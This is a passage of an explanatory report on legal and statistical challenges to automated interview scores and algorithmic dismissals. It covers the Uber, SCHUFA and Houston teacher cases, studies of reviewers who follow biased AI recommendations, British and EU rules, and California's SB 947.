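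If Friedman is right, HireVue's AI did not score D.K.'s answers, and the research on speech recognition does little to explain why she lost the promotion. The complaint contains no score or transcript. The return address and generic wording led D.K. to believe that HireVue's software had written the feedback, but a standard email from Intuit could look the same. Bussing writes in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* that the transcripts "were a mess", but the claim in the complaint is only that they were probably inaccurate. HireVue's settings for this position should show whether anyone had switched on automated scoring.

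The captioning claim does not depend on any of this. If D.K. could not follow some of the questions, her answers would have suffered whether software or a person judged them. Intuit's reply to her request would have been reasonable if the subtitles had worked. If they didn't, Intuit needed to offer something else, and the audit suggests that HireVue would have recommended another form of assessment. Intuit also had years of evidence of how well she communicated at work, and she says her supervisors had praised her communication. That is a good reason to doubt an interview that found her communication weak, though it doesn't prove she was the best candidate.

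The two agencies first investigate and may then try to settle the dispute. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that acts for employers, D.K. can go to court once she has a letter giving her the right to sue. Bussing expected the case to settle, but nobody had announced a settlement or ruling by early December 2026.

The federal part of the race claim has become harder to pursue. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that a presidential order directs the EEOC to stop pursuing claims based on unequal results without intent. D.K.'s captioning claim is a different kind of claim, and the Colorado agency enforces state law.

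Some assessments may disadvantage disabled people even when captions and transcripts are perfect. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria, a vendor whose Emotify test has applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. It also raised concerns about Criteria's AI video interviews.

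### Twelve employees and four dismissals

Statistics can reveal a small gap among thousands of applicants, but they rarely settle a redundancy case. Suppose an employer has a pool of twelve people, six of them over 40, and dismisses four, three of them over 40.

The employer kept three of the six older employees (50%) and five of the six younger ones (83%). The ratio of these retention rates is 0.6, below the four-fifths threshold, and the older employees were three times as likely to lose their jobs.

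Now suppose the employer had drawn the four names from a hat. There are 495 ways to choose four people from twelve. In 120 of them, three of the four are over 40, and in another 15, all four are. So the chance of a result at least this lopsided against the older employees is

(120 + 15) / 495 = 0.27

A fair draw would therefore produce such a result about 27% of the time. If we also count results equally lopsided against the younger employees, the figure is 55%.

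If the draw were fair, this result would occur 27% of the time. That is different from a 27% chance that the selection was fair, because the calculation doesn't measure how likely unfairness was to begin with.

That doesn't clear the employer either, because a pool of twelve is too small to reveal even strong bias reliably. Researchers often treat a result as statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Here, the result would be significant only if all four people dismissed were over 40, which chance would produce 3% of the time. If bias tripled each older employee's odds of dismissal, all four would be over 40 only about 18% of the time, so the test would miss the bias in more than four cases out of five.

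In a pool of 36 with the same proportions, where nine of the twelve people dismissed are over 40, the probability of a result at least this uneven arising by chance falls from 27% to about 4%, but few shops have 36 people doing the same job.

### What to examine in a small pool

If the employer used the same process in several places, an investigator can combine the results. The investigator should compare people within each pool and then add up the differences, so that a shop with mostly older staff does not distort the total. In ten pools like the one in the example, with 40 dismissals in all, a random draw would dismiss 20 people aged over 40 on average. If the employer actually dismissed 27, chance would produce a number that high only about 1% of the time.

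With a single pool, it helps to look at the scores on each criterion as well as who lost their job. If the older employees did as well as the others on appraisals and sales but much worse on the interview, their low interview scores need explaining. This pattern is a clue but not proof. With six people in each group, the average scores would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Repeating the selection without the interview, as described earlier, shows whether the interview changed who was dismissed. If three of the four people dismissed would still be over 40, another criterion, such as attendance, probably caused the gap in dismissals.

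The vendor may have the large sample that the employer lacks. An investigator should ask for impact ratios for the same version of the model, at the cut score the employer used, based on applicants' self-reported sex, race and age. The bias audits that New York City requires contain impact ratios, but an audit that pools many employers and jobs may not match the case. Good figures from the vendor make a biased model less likely, but they can't rule out that the software mistranscribed a particular person's answers.

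Rescoring a corrected transcript, as described earlier, gives better evidence for that than any group average. If the score rises from 30 to 55, the employee has direct evidence that the software marked her down for words she never said, even if she is the only person in the pool with her accent or disability. If the score barely changes, speech recognition was probably not the reason it was low.

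If an employee is disabled, the investigator should find out what she asked for, when she asked, what the employer offered and whether it worked during the interview. The investigator can easily test a promise of subtitles by opening the same interview and looking for them. The employer should also be able to say what other form of assessment it could have used. In a redundancy, there is usually an obvious alternative, because the employer has already seen the person do the job.

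## Checking whether a person really decided

A reviewer can usually catch answers that the software misheard, but only by listening to the recording. Human involvement also affects which legal rules apply. EU law generally forbids employers to leave a decision this serious to software. British law has allowed it since February 2026, provided certain safeguards are in place. From July 2027, California will ban dismissals based on software alone.

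Employers facing a complaint nearly always say that a person made the final decision. This is usually true in the narrow sense that someone approved the list or sent the letter, but that person may have been unable to reach a different result, or may never have considered one.

### The European rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing a job is clearly such an effect. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without any human intervention, so being rejected for a job can be one too.

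An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in a redundancy, because an employee who fears for her job can hardly refuse. An employer that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

An employer could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve every result. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Their guidelines require the human's part to be more than symbolic and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

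This rule probably applied to the MAC make-up artists, because their redundancy process was in 2020, when Britain had left the EU but still followed the GDPR. Nobody ruled on whether MAC had complied with it.

### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The best-known court test of the rule involved four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Uber told them the decision was final. Three of the four messages did not specify what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

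Uber said its software used dozens of rules to flag possible fraud, and that its risk team then investigated. The team had to follow internal protocols and look beyond the facts the software supplied, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. Based on this explanation, the Amsterdam district court accepted in March 2021 that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

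In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Krakow was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted temporarily blocked drivers before deciding whether to make the block permanent. TaxiPoint, a taxi trade publication, adds that Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

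The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. An interview gives the driver a chance to provide information that the software didn't have, though it does not prove that the reviewer had an open mind.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The district court accepted it, while the appeal court wanted evidence that staff had done something meaningful in these particular cases. An employer with a sensible written policy but no records would do well under the district court's approach and badly under the appeal court's. Uber lost the appeal because it could not show what its staff had contributed. The ruling does not establish that the drivers were innocent of fraud, or that nobody in Krakow looked at their files.

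The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated part of the decisions. In October 2023, a judge found that Uber had mostly supplied more information about the human review instead, and that it owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

People sometimes confuse these rulings with a separate Amsterdam order from 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to take drivers back. This was a default judgment, meaning Uber had not defended the claim, so it is much weaker evidence about what Uber's reviewers did.

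The parallel case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, was about pay and profiling. Ola's system automatically fined drivers when it judged a ride invalid. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the district court found these fines significant enough for the rule to apply. In 2023 the appeal court also treated Ola's "fraud probability score", an estimate of how likely a driver was to cheat, as an automated decision.

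In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, with no human involvement. Even a temporary suspension was significant because the driver could not earn anything while it lasted.

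Uber disputes this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that it has never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and that it would appeal the fine. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million a driver, is misleading because the case also covered temporary suspensions and ran from 2018 to 2022, and the authority based the fine on Uber's turnover.

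### Amazon Flex and Xsolla

Amazon Flex drivers are contractors who deliver parcels in their own cars. In June 2021 Spencer Soper reported for Bloomberg that software tracked their work, rated them and closed accounts with little human involvement. Stephen Normandin had delivered parcels in Phoenix for almost four years when an automated email ended his contract. He said Amazon had penalised him for things he could not control, such as apartment complexes with locked gates.

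Drivers had ten days to appeal, and if they lost, they could pay $200 to go to arbitration. Former managers told Soper that Amazon knew the software would make mistakes, but thought it was cheaper to accept them than to pay people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace.

Amazon called the complaints anecdotal and said they did not represent the experience of the vast majority of Flex drivers. It also said it had invested heavily in showing drivers where they stood and investigated every appeal. Soper interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly removed them, but the sample is too small to estimate how often the software was wrong. Even if Amazon investigates every appeal, an appeal is a poor substitute for checking the decision before removing the driver. The driver loses income while waiting, has to work out what went wrong, and may give up on a job that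 pays by the shift.

Alexander Agapitov, chief executive of the video-game payments company Xsolla, took responsibility for dismissing about 150 people in August 2021, mostly from its office in the Russian city of Perm. He told them by email that a "big data team" had analysed their activity in work software, including Gmail, chats and documents, and had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive employees".

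Agapitov defended the cuts by pointing to slower growth, and the company did not blame the software. People clearly decided to cut jobs and to use activity data to choose whose. But the email gives no sign that anyone considered each employee individually. If Agapitov approved the list as a whole, the software in effect chose who lost their jobs.

Activity data also need a human check because they can miss a lot of work. Someone who spends the day talking to customers or helping a colleague in person leaves little trace in a document system. A manager who knew the staff could have noticed that this work was missing.

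### When the score is the decision

Vendors commonly say that their software only informs the employer, which then decides. A similar argument reached the EU Court of Justice after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, about her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the probability that someone would repay, and that the lender made the decision.

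The court rejected this in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The court worried that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the person would have nobody to turn to for the protections in Article 22. SCHUFA could say that it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

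An interview score can fit this reasoning closely. The vendor calculates it, and the employer, who often can't explain it, uses it to decide whether to start or end a contract. If an employer automatically rejects everyone in the lowest band, the score is the decision, even if a recruiter sends the emails. The score probably isn't the decision if managers only glance at it after comparing appraisals.

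A redundancy with several criteria falls between these cases. The court did not say how much weight a score must carry before a decision draws strongly on it. A good way to gauge a score's weight is to compare what happened to people with low and high scores. Suppose that, across several shops, 19 of the 20 people in the lowest band lost their jobs, but only five of the 40 in the higher bands did. The employer would struggle to argue that the band was a minor factor. If only seven of the 20 had lost their jobs, that argument would be much more believable. People with low scores may also have had poor appraisals, so the comparison should take account of the other criteria.

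*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, because the ruling came after Britain stopped following EU law, but they can take it into account.

### What to look for

The employer should name the person who decided and say whether that person was allowed to overrule the score. A junior employee who needs permission to disagree with the score, but not to follow it, has little real authority. If two people had to approve the decision, as at Uber, it matters whether the second knew what the first had concluded, because two separate reviews are a better check than one review that a second person endorses.

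**What else did the reviewer see?** A reviewer who has only a name and a score band has no basis for disagreeing with the score. They need at least the recording or a transcript, and in a redundancy they should also have the appraisals, the sales figures and anything the employee has said in her defence. The dated records described earlier should show whether the reviewer wrote their own assessment before seeing the score.

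The time a manager spent on the review is often the easiest thing to check. Eight answers of two minutes each take 16 minutes to watch, so 30 interviews take eight hours. If, according to the log, a manager approved all 30 results in 40 minutes, they can't have watched them all. Reading transcripts is quicker, and a manager who already knows the staff may not need long for an obvious case. But a minute or so per interview is not enough to discover that the software misheard someone.

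**How often did they depart from the score?** There is a rough way to estimate how much disagreement to expect. In HireVue's 2024 study, the software's scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. If a person marked the recordings without seeing the scores, then by the formula used earlier,

½ − arcsin(0.66) / π = 0.27

so about 27 of every 100 people in the bottom half by software score would be in the top half by human rating. The true figure for one reviewer is probably higher, since the 0.66 came from comparing the software with the average of several raters.

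Suppose an employer flags people in the bottom half and a reviewer agrees with every result. A reviewer who marked each recording independently, with a 73% chance of agreeing on each, would match all the results for four people about 28% of the time (0.73 to the power of four). For 40 people, this would happen less than once in 100,000 times. Perfect agreement is therefore strong evidence against independent review at a large company, but weak evidence at a single shop.

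A reviewer who sensibly gives the score some weight will disagree less often than this. A few changes don't prove that someone really reviewed the scores, though. A manager might save a favourite and accept the other scores without checking them, so the reasons for the changes matter as well as the number.

Estée Lauder has not published answers to any of these questions, and the dispute over whether anyone watched the MAC videos remains open.

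### Whether reviewers correct the software or copy it

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority may just follow the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Some participants got recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a biased system, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. Some followed it even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

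The experiment made it easy to follow the software's recommendations. The candidates were about equally qualified, so accepting a recommendation did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and the participants were not choosing their own colleagues. Managers who know the people involved might resist more. Still, the bias in the final choices came from the software, and the people who were supposed to check it often accepted its biased recommendations.

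Professionals also seem to follow discriminatory software. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the software.

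More accurate software can make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI help. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. Experienced recruiters were especially affected, according to Kaya and Bogers's summary of the study in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). So an employer can't assume that its decisions will improve when a vendor improves the software.

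Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result in 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Software suggested candidates for each job, and recruiters could use the list or ignore it before searching for themselves. The recruiters' own lists were more balanced between men and women than the software's. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for more people.

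The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often according to how hard they thought the job would be to fill, so this was not a randomised experiment. The study also measured gender balance, not how often recruiters copied the software's suggestions. And the recruiters could improve on the list, because they viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job and could add anyone from a database of over 180,000. A manager with a ranked list of twelve staff can only swap one colleague for another.

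People can also make decisions worse by overruling software. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examined 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Staff hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations got workers who left sooner. This is the best evidence for employers that want managers to stick to the score, so a high rate of disagreement isn't good in itself.

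But those managers were choosing between applicants, not staff they already knew. In a redundancy, it is sensible for the manager to assess each employee's past work and record a view before seeing the interview score, then explain any difference between the two. This makes the manager less likely to copy the score, and also makes it harder to overrule it without good reason.

### The new British rule

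On 5 February 2026, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. An employer may now make a significant decision solely by automated means without fitting it into one of the old exceptions. But it must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An employer could use such data unintentionally. If an employee mentions in her interview that she managed a project while recovering from cancer, software that scores the transcript is processing information about her health.

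Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. An interview score that estimates someone's teamwork or adaptability is clearly profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so an employer should check for these before relying on a borderline case.

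In the ICO's example of 10,000 applicants, recruiters who looked only at the top 500 would have no meaningful involvement in rejecting the other 9,500. This rule would now allow that, but the employer would owe all 9,500 people the safeguards. Unfair dismissal law still gives employees more protection.

### Platform workers in the EU

EU law has moved in the opposite direction for drivers and couriers. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account, even if the worker consents to an automated decision. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to overrule them, and must not punish those staff for doing so. Protecting reviewers this way is a good idea for any employer, since a reviewer who fears punishment for overruling a system will tend to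 approve its decisions.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Drivers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so their rights under it depend on whether their country has passed that law. The directive does not cover shop staff or drivers in Britain.

Uber uses software to set drivers' pay and allocate rides, as well as to remove drivers from the platform. In a collective claim in Amsterdam, WIE International, a foundation acting for Uber drivers, argues that the automated pay and ride decisions also break Article 22. A driver who keeps an account but gets few rides may lose nearly as much as one who is removed.

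### California's first attempt and its second

California's legislature passed SB 7, a broad bill on workplace software, in 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He agreed that such software could harm workers. But in his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he criticised "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a limit on using customer ratings, which can help employers reward good staff.

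Business groups had lobbied for the veto. The state's chamber of commerce called the bill's approach "sweeping" (CalChamber, 2025). State senator Choi complained in a letter that the bill regulated low-risk tools and covered decisions in which people were involved (*Veto Request*, 2025). Choi also thought it unfair that unions could agree to waive the rules in their contracts.

The second attempt, SB 947, was narrower from the start. It did not require employers to warn staff in advance or to notify applicants, and it dropped the limit on customer ratings. Business groups still opposed it, telling the committee that it would burden firms of every size, lead to expensive lawsuits over small mistakes, and discourage tools that might reduce bias. Supporters cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions alone. The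 survey came from ResumeBuilder, a CV business, so these figures deserve some caution.

Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators then narrowed the bill further, dropping independent contractors from its coverage and removing workers' right to bring their own lawsuits for damages. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

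Under the California law, employers can still rely heavily on AI to decide to fire someone if a person backs up the result. The June version required that person to investigate independently, but the final text does not, and it lets them use the same data that the software used. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) made the law sound stricter by reporting a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

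For an interview score, this could mean that a manager watches the recording and agrees. That would catch a bad transcript, but it wouldn't reveal that someone who interviews poorly is excellent at the job. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files and other evidence. The text lists these only as things the reviewer may use, but employers would still be wise to follow the law firm's advice, because someone asked to corroborate a result tends to look for support and stop when they find it.

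An employer that relied primarily on software must also give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied on software in this way, that a person reviewed and corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her data that the system used.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 40 people without notices would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, a small sum for a large company. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees, so the total could be much higher.

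The law would not cover a rejected applicant or someone refused promotion, as D.K. was at Intuit. It would cover Amazon Flex drivers only if they counted as employees. It would probably cover an employee laid off partly because of an interview score, since a layoff ends her employment. But the text does not define "termination", and an employer might argue that the word means dismissal for something the employee did.

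### Between "solely" and "primarily"

California's law does not define "primarily" either. As the redundancy example showed, a score's share of the marks can be very different from its share of the differences between people's totals. The obvious reading, that a score is the primary basis if it carries more than half the marks, can therefore be misleading. The table gives three imaginary employers, assuming that the interview scores are unrelated to the other criteria.

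| Employer | Interview's share of the marks | Spread of interview scores | Interview's share of the differences in totals |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 25% | Wide | 88% |
| B | 25% | Very narrow | 7% |
| C | 60% | Very narrow | 3% |

(Employers A and B use the earlier weights and spreads for managers' ratings and sales, with standard deviations of 15 and 1.5 points for the interview. At C, managers' ratings carry 30% of the marks and sales 10%, both with a standard deviation of 10, against 1 for the interview.)

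If only the marks count, C relied primarily on the interview and A did not. But the interview made almost no difference at C, while at A it largely determined who lost their job. Looking at the interview's effect on the outcome would make more sense, but employers can't be sure that a California court will do so.

The employer is the first to judge whether it relied primarily on the software. If it concludes that it did not, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that software was involved. An employer that wants to avoid sending notice can add a few criteria on which everyone gets similar marks, so that the interview score still determines the outcome.

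Once someone bringing a case has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the law requires the employer to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. But the sentence that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and does not mention termination at that point. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from an earlier version that covered contractors, and the rest of the sentence does mention termination, so a court will probably apply it to dismissals, but until one does, an employer can argue that it doesn't apply.

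European law uses the narrower word "solely", but the Uber appeal and *SCHUFA* have widened its reach. An employer can't avoid the law by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, or by pointing out that a different company produced the score. A manager who properly weighs a low interview score against good appraisals, and still chooses the employee for redundancy, has probably made a human decision under either system, even if the employee would have kept her job without the interview.

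## Getting an explanation and challenging the result

An employee who has lost her job after an automated video interview may want four things from her employer: notice that it used software, her data and score, the reasons for the result, and a new decision by someone who can change the result.

An employer can grant any of these without granting the next. It can tell her in the invitation that AI may assess the recording without giving her a score. Lizzie, at MAC, learned she was in the lowest band, but the reply to her appeal gave no reason she could dispute. An employer can also give full reasons, including which answer lost her the most marks, and still refuse to review the case because it has already cut the post. Asking for each thing by name helps, because an employer can answer a request for "an explanation" with a paragraph about the technology.

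### Houston's teachers

The most useful court ruling on checking a score is about schoolteachers. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated its teachers partly on a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved students' test results. SAS, a private software company, calculated it. In 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued the district, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out the facts in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

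The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test results with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference was:

index = (students' growth − average growth) / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. Suppose a teacher's students' scores grew three points less than average. If the standard error is 1.4, the index is −2.14 and she is in the lowest band. If the standard error is 1.6, perhaps because she taught fewer students, the index is −1.88 and she is in the band above.

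For most of the period, student performance made up half of a teacher's overall rating. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, meaning those with very low value-added scores. But 75% to 80% of those teachers stayed over the next few years.

The district said it had dismissed nobody solely because of the score, but the court thought the evidence suggested otherwise. Four teachers had received letters saying the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them over their students' lack of progress or their value-added scores. The union's president identified 12 members who had lost permanent contracts because of low scores, though all had resigned, retired or moved to other work before any formal hearing.

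None of these teachers could check the calculation. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores either, even with much more access to the code than any teacher would get.

The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's results.

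The district asked the court to reject the claims without a trial. In May 2017 the court refused to reject the most important one, which was about procedure. Under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, a state cannot take someone's property without due process, and a teacher's contract counts as property for this purpose. A teacher facing dismissal must therefore be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it.

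The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The court held that a general description of value-added scoring was not enough for the teachers, just as a general description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough for the controllers.

The district also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. The court did not believe this, because the district's own policy used the score to define who was ineffective. The district's other argument was that the Constitution could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The court agreed, but held that this did not allow the district to violate its teachers' rights. If a public employer cannot use a secret score fairly, it has to stop using the score, but the vendor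 can keep its secret.

The ruling sent the teachers' claim to trial without deciding it. The court rejected their separate argument that the score was irrational. One of their own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the court said governments may use blunt tools. So the surviving claim did not depend on showing that the scores were bad in general. Someone challenging an interview score can likewise accept that such scores predict performance for most people and still ask whether the software calculated hers correctly.

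The case settled that October. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the teachers' national union, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. The district also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The promise about dismissals required little change from the district at the time, since it had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016. Education Week (2017) counted the Houston lawsuit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had filed over such scores around the country.

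### Scoring errors in Washington

Teacher ratings in Washington, DC, show what can go wrong in such a calculation. The city's public schools introduced a rating system called IMPACT in 2009, and a value-added score made up half of some teachers' ratings. In 2011 the district dismissed 206 teachers for poor ratings. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher. People who had watched her teach gave her good reports, Bill Turque wrote in The Washington Post in 2012, but her value-added score pulled her rating down.

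A value-added score depends on where the students started. Suppose a child would score 40 at the start of the year, but someone tampered with last year's test and the recorded score is 55. If the child reaches 50 by the summer, the teacher has added ten points, but the records show a loss of five. Wysocki suspected something like this because many of her students came from a school where an unusual number of test answers had been erased and corrected. The district didn't change her rating. Nobody has proved that she lost her job because of tampering, but she couldn't get a fresh decision even though she could see her score and had a plausible theory about it.

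The district later found a calculation error that no teacher could have found. In December 2013 it announced that the error, made by its contractor, Mathematica, had given 44 teachers the wrong rating for the previous school year, about a tenth of those with value-added scores. Roughly half the ratings were too high and half too low, and the district had dismissed one teacher because of the error.

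Only one of the 44 wrong ratings led to a wrongful dismissal, because most errors don't move a teacher across the cutoff for dismissal. A teacher just below the cutoff has the most to gain from a check, but she can't tell from the score alone whether she needs one.

### Why private employees can't use the Houston argument

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the state, which includes a Texas school district but not a private company such as Estée Lauder or Intuit. An employee of such a company therefore cannot claim under the Constitution that her employer denied her due process.

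A second obstacle is that most private employees in the United States work at will, so they have no property interest in their jobs. The Houston teachers had one because their contracts protected them for a fixed term or until there was good cause to dismiss them. Even a public employee may lack this interest if nothing in her contract or in state law secures her job. The reasoning is still useful in a negotiation or an appeal, but a private employee needs some other law to make her employer answer.

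### Data requests and fair dismissal in Britain

A British employee can begin with a data access request, which is free and needs no lawyer. The employer normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. She should ask for the recording, the transcript the software scored, her score for each competency, her overall score and band, and anything managers wrote about her. If the decision was solely automated, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and for the human review described earlier.

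The request covers her own data, so it won't usually produce her colleagues' marks. The employer can also withhold some material, including legal advice. British data protection law exempts what candidates write or record during an exam and lets the examiner release the marks later. It defines an exam broadly enough to include some tests of skill at work, so an employer might argue that a recorded interview is one. That would be a poor reason to withhold a transcript from someone who has lost her job, but she should be ready for that argument.

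Unfair dismissal law covers more, because a tribunal examines the employer's whole procedure. The tribunal decides whether the employer acted reasonably, not whether it would have chosen the same person itself. An employee currently usually needs two years' service to claim, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027.

Under the standard guidance, from the 1982 case *Williams v Compair Maxam*, the criteria should also not depend solely on one manager's opinion, and the employer should apply them fairly. A software score largely meets the first requirement because no manager's opinion goes into it. It is harder to show that the employer applied the criteria fairly if nobody there knows what lowered the employee's score.

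An employer has to consult while it can still change its mind, and an employee can't say much about a score she hasn't seen. But late disclosure may be enough. In *Haycocks v ADP RPO* (2024), a recruiter learned his redundancy scores only after his dismissal, in time for his appeal. The Court of Appeal held that the appeal had given him a fair chance to challenge them and restored a ruling that the dismissal was fair. An employer that discloses only a number at the appeal is in a weaker position, because the employee still can't tell what to dispute.

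An employer is not strictly required to offer an appeal against redundancy, but failing to offer one counts against it. In *Gwynedd Council v Barratt* (2021), a Welsh council closed a school and told the staff to apply for posts at its replacement. Two teachers who were not appointed lost their jobs and had no appeal. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's finding of unfair dismissal. The tribunal had also objected to the council making the teachers apply for what amounted to their own jobs, which is close to what MAC did.

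Some precedents also favour employers. In *British Aerospace v Green* (1995), the Court of Appeal said tribunals should not mark everyone again if the employer had set up a fair system and there was no sign that it was misapplied. The court also refused to order the company to hand over the assessments of the people it had kept. An employee may therefore need to find a specific flaw, such as a garbled transcript, before she can see her colleagues' assessments. Tribunals also give employers more freedom in interviewing for really new posts, because the employer has to judge how someone will do a job that nobody has done yet.

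All of these cases involved human judgement, so how a tribunal would treat a software score is partly a guess. An employer that produced the transcript, the marking scheme and a manager who could discuss them would probably be safe. An employer with only the vendor's brochure would be asking the tribunal to trust a score that the employer could not explain.

A successful appeal can lead to someone else losing her job. If a corrected transcript raises one employee's score, a colleague may now have the lowest total, much as correcting one teacher's score in Houston could have changed other teachers' results. Employers should hear appeals before anyone's notice runs out and before telling the remaining employees that their jobs are safe.

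### A €10 phone contract

The leading EU ruling on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so seeing it did not tell her why she had failed.

According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

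A general account of the system isn't enough either. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* points to passages in the ruling that require the information to relate to the individual case. The pasted sentence Lizzie received about 15,000 data points would surely have failed to meet this requirement.

Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

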